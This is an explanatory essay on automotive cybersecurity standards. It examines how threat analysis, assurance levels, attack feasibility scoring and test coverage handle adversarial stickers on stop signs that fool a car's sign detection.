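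Recommendation 10-12 advises manufacturers to test a component to confirm that its remaining unidentified weaknesses and vulnerabilities are minimised. The recommendation is not binding, and it doesn't specify what test result would confirm this.

The standard also requires the manufacturer to check that its threat analysis is complete with respect to the item definition. This check does not detect a point of entry that both leave out. The standard separately requires a description of the item's operational environment, where an analyst could include altered road signs if she thinks of them.

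A low risk rating can also remove an attack from testing. The manufacturer may skip the whole clause on product development, including the coverage requirement, for threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, the lowest of five. An analyst who wrongly rates a sticker attack as almost impossible could therefore prevent the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

The release decision depends on a cybersecurity case, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. The manufacturer may release the product only if this argument is convincing and any independent assessment confirms it. A coverage figure can be part of the evidence, but no value is enough by itself.

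The definitions are broad enough to include stickers on road signs, although they don't mention them. An attack, for example, is a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat scenario. The asset under attack is the car's own reading of the sign, which answers a possible objection from manufacturers that systems outside the vehicle are out of scope.

### From a threat to a test case

Marksteiner, Schmittner and colleagues, in *From TARA to Test*, show how a manufacturer can turn a threat analysis into tests. They used a standard car with one internal network and an added infotainment system that ran on Android. The attacker wanted to falsify the speed display through a wireless connection. They built the test in four steps:

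1. A threat modelling tool compared a model of the car with a collection of known threats and listed 103 threats.
2. The team linked threats into attack trees by matching the result of one threat with the conditions that another needs. One path led from access to the infotainment system, through control of it and then of the dashboard, to false readings on the display.
3. They assigned each move along the path one or more actions from a fixed vocabulary. The attacker scans for a known Bluetooth weakness and exploits it, connects the system to a hotspot, opens a debugging connection and sends false messages over the car's network.
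4. They added details of the particular car, such as the attack code and the format of its messages, so that software could run the test.

Each action can have start conditions and an expected result, so the software can determine whether the attack succeeded. The sequence of actions along one path forms one test scenario.

A team could treat the sticker branch of the stop-sign tree the same way, with a drive towards the altered sign as the last action. But Marksteiner and colleagues' vocabulary consists of scanning, exploiting and executing software, so the team would have to add physical actions and have somebody carry them out.

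Testing each of the ten scenarios in that tree once would cover 100% of its paths. However, the sticker test would use only one pattern, although its branch includes every pattern an attacker might print. Marksteiner and colleagues suggest combining different values in the tests to increase coverage efficiently, which would help more with positions and distances than with patterns. They also limit their claim to attack paths that the threat analysis has discovered.

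### How assurance levels set the depth of testing

An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 describes cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which express how thorough the engineering and testing should be. The annex gives guidance and adds no requirements. ISO/SAE 8475 develops the idea further. *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists ISO/SAE 8475 as a draft with the edition date July 2026.

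*Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) explains that the manufacturer assigns a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) to each cybersecurity goal, based on the impact of the related threats and on the attack vector, which describes how close the attacker has to be. Requirements inherit the level of their goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. Marksteiner and colleagues assign CAL 3 to the goal of protecting the main controller of a driverless shuttle, which could steer the shuttle into an obstacle if somebody altered the controller's software.

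The level then influences the breadth and depth of testing. Breadth concerns which activities the team carries out. The draft's examples include tests against requirements, penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attacks, fuzzing and mutation testing. Depth concerns how the team derives its test cases. The draft takes four methods from ISO/SAE 21434, which a team could apply to the stop sign as follows:

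| Method | Possible test with stickers |
|---|---|
| Analysis of requirements | If the car must register a sign with 5% of its face covered, cover 5% and drive past |
| Equivalence classes | Divide the face into five areas and test one sticker in each |
| Boundary values | Test stickers that cover slightly less and slightly more than 5% |
| Error guessing | Try patterns that have defeated other cars |

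A manufacturer might use only the first method at a low level and all four at a high one. The examples don't specify how many stickers a team must try. Equivalence classes also depend on the uniformity hypothesis, which is weak for optimised patterns, so even the most thorough testing on this list could miss an effective pattern.

A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) can also determine who checks the work. Wooderson proposes that CAL 1 should require no cybersecurity assessment. At CAL 2, the assessor should not report to the same direct superior as the team being assessed. At CAL 3, the assessor should also be independent of the department's management, resources and authority to release the product. This independence would reduce the temptation to choose a coverage metric that makes the testing look more thorough than it was, although an independent assessor can overlook the same attacks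 as the team.

Rating attacks by attack vector suits perception systems poorly. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains that the usual scale rates an attack as more feasible if the attacker can carry it out from further away. A sticker attack requires someone to stand at the road sign, so it could get a lower cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), and less testing, than an internet attack with the same impact. That may be reasonable if the attacker can reach only one car, but a sticker on a busy road affects every vulnerable car that passes.

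### Specifying how hard an attack should be

A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) describes how thorough the work is but not how strong the defence is. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is meant to fill this gap by specifying how difficult an attack should be after the manufacturer has added its protections. In December 2025, Wooderson expected TAF to appear in a guidance-only annex of ISO/SAE 8475 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*).

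Marksteiner and colleagues illustrate TAF with the goal of protecting a message from alteration. TAF 1 might call for a cryptographic hash, TAF 2 for symmetric encryption and TAF 3 for asymmetric encryption. They note that such a list can become obsolete as technology changes. Defining each level by the expertise, equipment and time an attacker needs is more flexible but more subjective. This second approach seems better for stickers, because there is no comparable ranked list of standard defences against them.

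Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a points system that could make such a target more precise. It comes from EVITA, a European project on the security of vehicle networks, and adds up points for five factors. The table applies it to two attackers with stickers, using illustrative estimates.

| Factor | Copies a published pattern | Develops a new pattern for this car |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day: 0 | Up to six months: 10 |
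| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited, at a public sign: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 0 | 20 |

A total of 0 to 9 means an attack needs only basic resources, while 20 to 24 counts as high. A manufacturer could set a target of at least 20 points for hiding the stop sign. This target reflects how hard a weakness is to find for an attacker who is looking for it. Most coverage percentages don't measure rarity in this sense.

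The target is hard to test. Suppose a team of experts (6 points) has one month (4), public information (0) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 14 points. Their failure would suggest that the attack needs more than 14 points, but not that it needs 20. The attack's score would also drop to zero once somebody published a working pattern.

### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of type approval, the official permission a manufacturer needs before it can sell a vehicle model. It requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system and, according to *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity*, to carry out verification and validation testing.

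An annex of the regulation lists threats, and the manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider all of them as well as any other relevant risk. The list is in effect a minimum coverage requirement. Most entries concern servers, communication links, software updates and stored data. The list includes false satellite navigation signals and interference with sensors, but not altered road signs. A manufacturer could therefore consider every listed threat and still miss altered signs, though the requirement to consider other relevant risks gives an authority grounds to ask about them.

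Regulation 155 doesn't set a number of tests or a coverage percentage. Marksteiner and colleagues criticise both Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 for lacking detail on how to test, and Wooderson calls ISO/SAE 21434's verification and validation requirements "very high-level". The planned ISO/SAE TR 8477 is meant to give more guidance, but as a technical report it will contain no requirements. It will refer to SAE International's *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025), a 90-page information report.

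A UN working party developed a separate assessment method for automated driving that combines several kinds of evidence. De Gelder and colleagues report that the method requires test scenarios that adequately cover the operational design domain (ODD). Of the UN requirements, this one best suits a coverage metric, because an ODD is a list of conditions and a team can count how many of them its scenarios include.

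But "adequately" doesn't set a numerical threshold. De Gelder and colleagues suggest taking the description of the ODD from ISO 34503 and the matching tags from ISO 34504. Two manufacturers who did this would measure coverage using the same vocabulary, but they would still have to choose the scenario categories and how many recordings each combination of tag and category needs. A regulator who wanted comparable percentages would have to fix those choices too.

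A requirement to cover the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't by itself call for adversarial testing. An attacker's choice of pattern isn't one of the conditions in an ODD, so a team could cover the whole domain without testing an adversarial sticker.

A newer international standard, published in Britain by BSI as *BS ISO 34505:2025 Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), deals with selecting tests. According to BSI, it describes how to evaluate test cases by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to assess their coverage of requirements and the operational domain. The choice of criterion matters for attacks. A deliberately hidden stop sign would rank low by frequency in ordinary traffic but high by criticality, because the car might enter the junction without braking.

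### Safety standards and guidance on AI

ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. A typical case is a camera system that works as designed but misses a stop sign in low sun. The standard aims to reduce both known and unknown scenarios in which the car behaves dangerously. The manufacturer sets, and must justify, its own criteria for acceptable risk and its own validation targets.

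This resembles the problem of undiscovered attacks, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. It covers a faded sign, or one on which someone has stuck an advertisement without thinking about cars, while a sticker designed to fool the detector falls under cybersecurity. The same physical test can serve both purposes, but counting the ordinary dirty and damaged signs tested is no substitute for searching for attacks as an attacker would.

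ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, design errors or hardware faults, and it calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. It doesn't set pass or fail criteria for safety performance. It calls for a security plan but leaves the technical details to other documents.

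The clearest reference to neural coverage is in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems. It describes measures such as neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage. Because it is a technical report, it doesn't require any particular score. A manufacturer that cited it would still have to address the experiments in which higher neural coverage mostly failed to predict more faults.

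### Fixed thresholds or justified arguments

ISO/SAE 21434 is the most explicit of these documents about the role of coverage figures, requiring testers to use them to judge whether testing was sufficient. The UN method for automated driving encourages the use of a coverage figure but does not prescribe one. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 rely mainly on a safety argument, which a coverage figure may support.

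Wooderson explains that a single rule for scaling tests is hard to standardise because ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the whole supply chain, from chip designers to carmakers, and the same method doesn't suit every level. Formal methods for checking hardware, for example, don't apply to a complete vehicle. He suggests separate profiles that companies at each level could agree on, with the aim of gaining enough confidence without doing too little engineering or too much.

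He also asks whether to link assurance levels to independent security evaluation, which other industries already use for products such as smartcards and secure microcontrollers. Accredited laboratories could produce comparable results that several countries recognise. The commonly cited drawbacks are that evaluation is slow and expensive, is hard to extend to the many kinds of automotive system, and requires companies to control the disclosure of their designs.

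Since perfect security is infeasible, Marksteiner and colleagues propose calling a system sufficiently secure if no attack path takes less than a set amount of effort. With a threshold of 20 hours, a system would pass against the optimised sticker in the earlier tree, which takes 43 hours. If plain patches worked, it would fail against them, because they take only two. The result depends on the easiest attack rather than the number of attacks tried. Like the tree, this method misses attacks that nobody has listed, because their effort has not been calculated.

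A fixed coverage percentage would be easier to enforce but easier to manipulate. If an authority required tests of 80% of the leaves in an attack tree, a team just below that figure could pass by merging leaves instead of running more tests. The authority could prevent this by prescribing the tree, but it would then have to update it whenever researchers published a new kind of attack.
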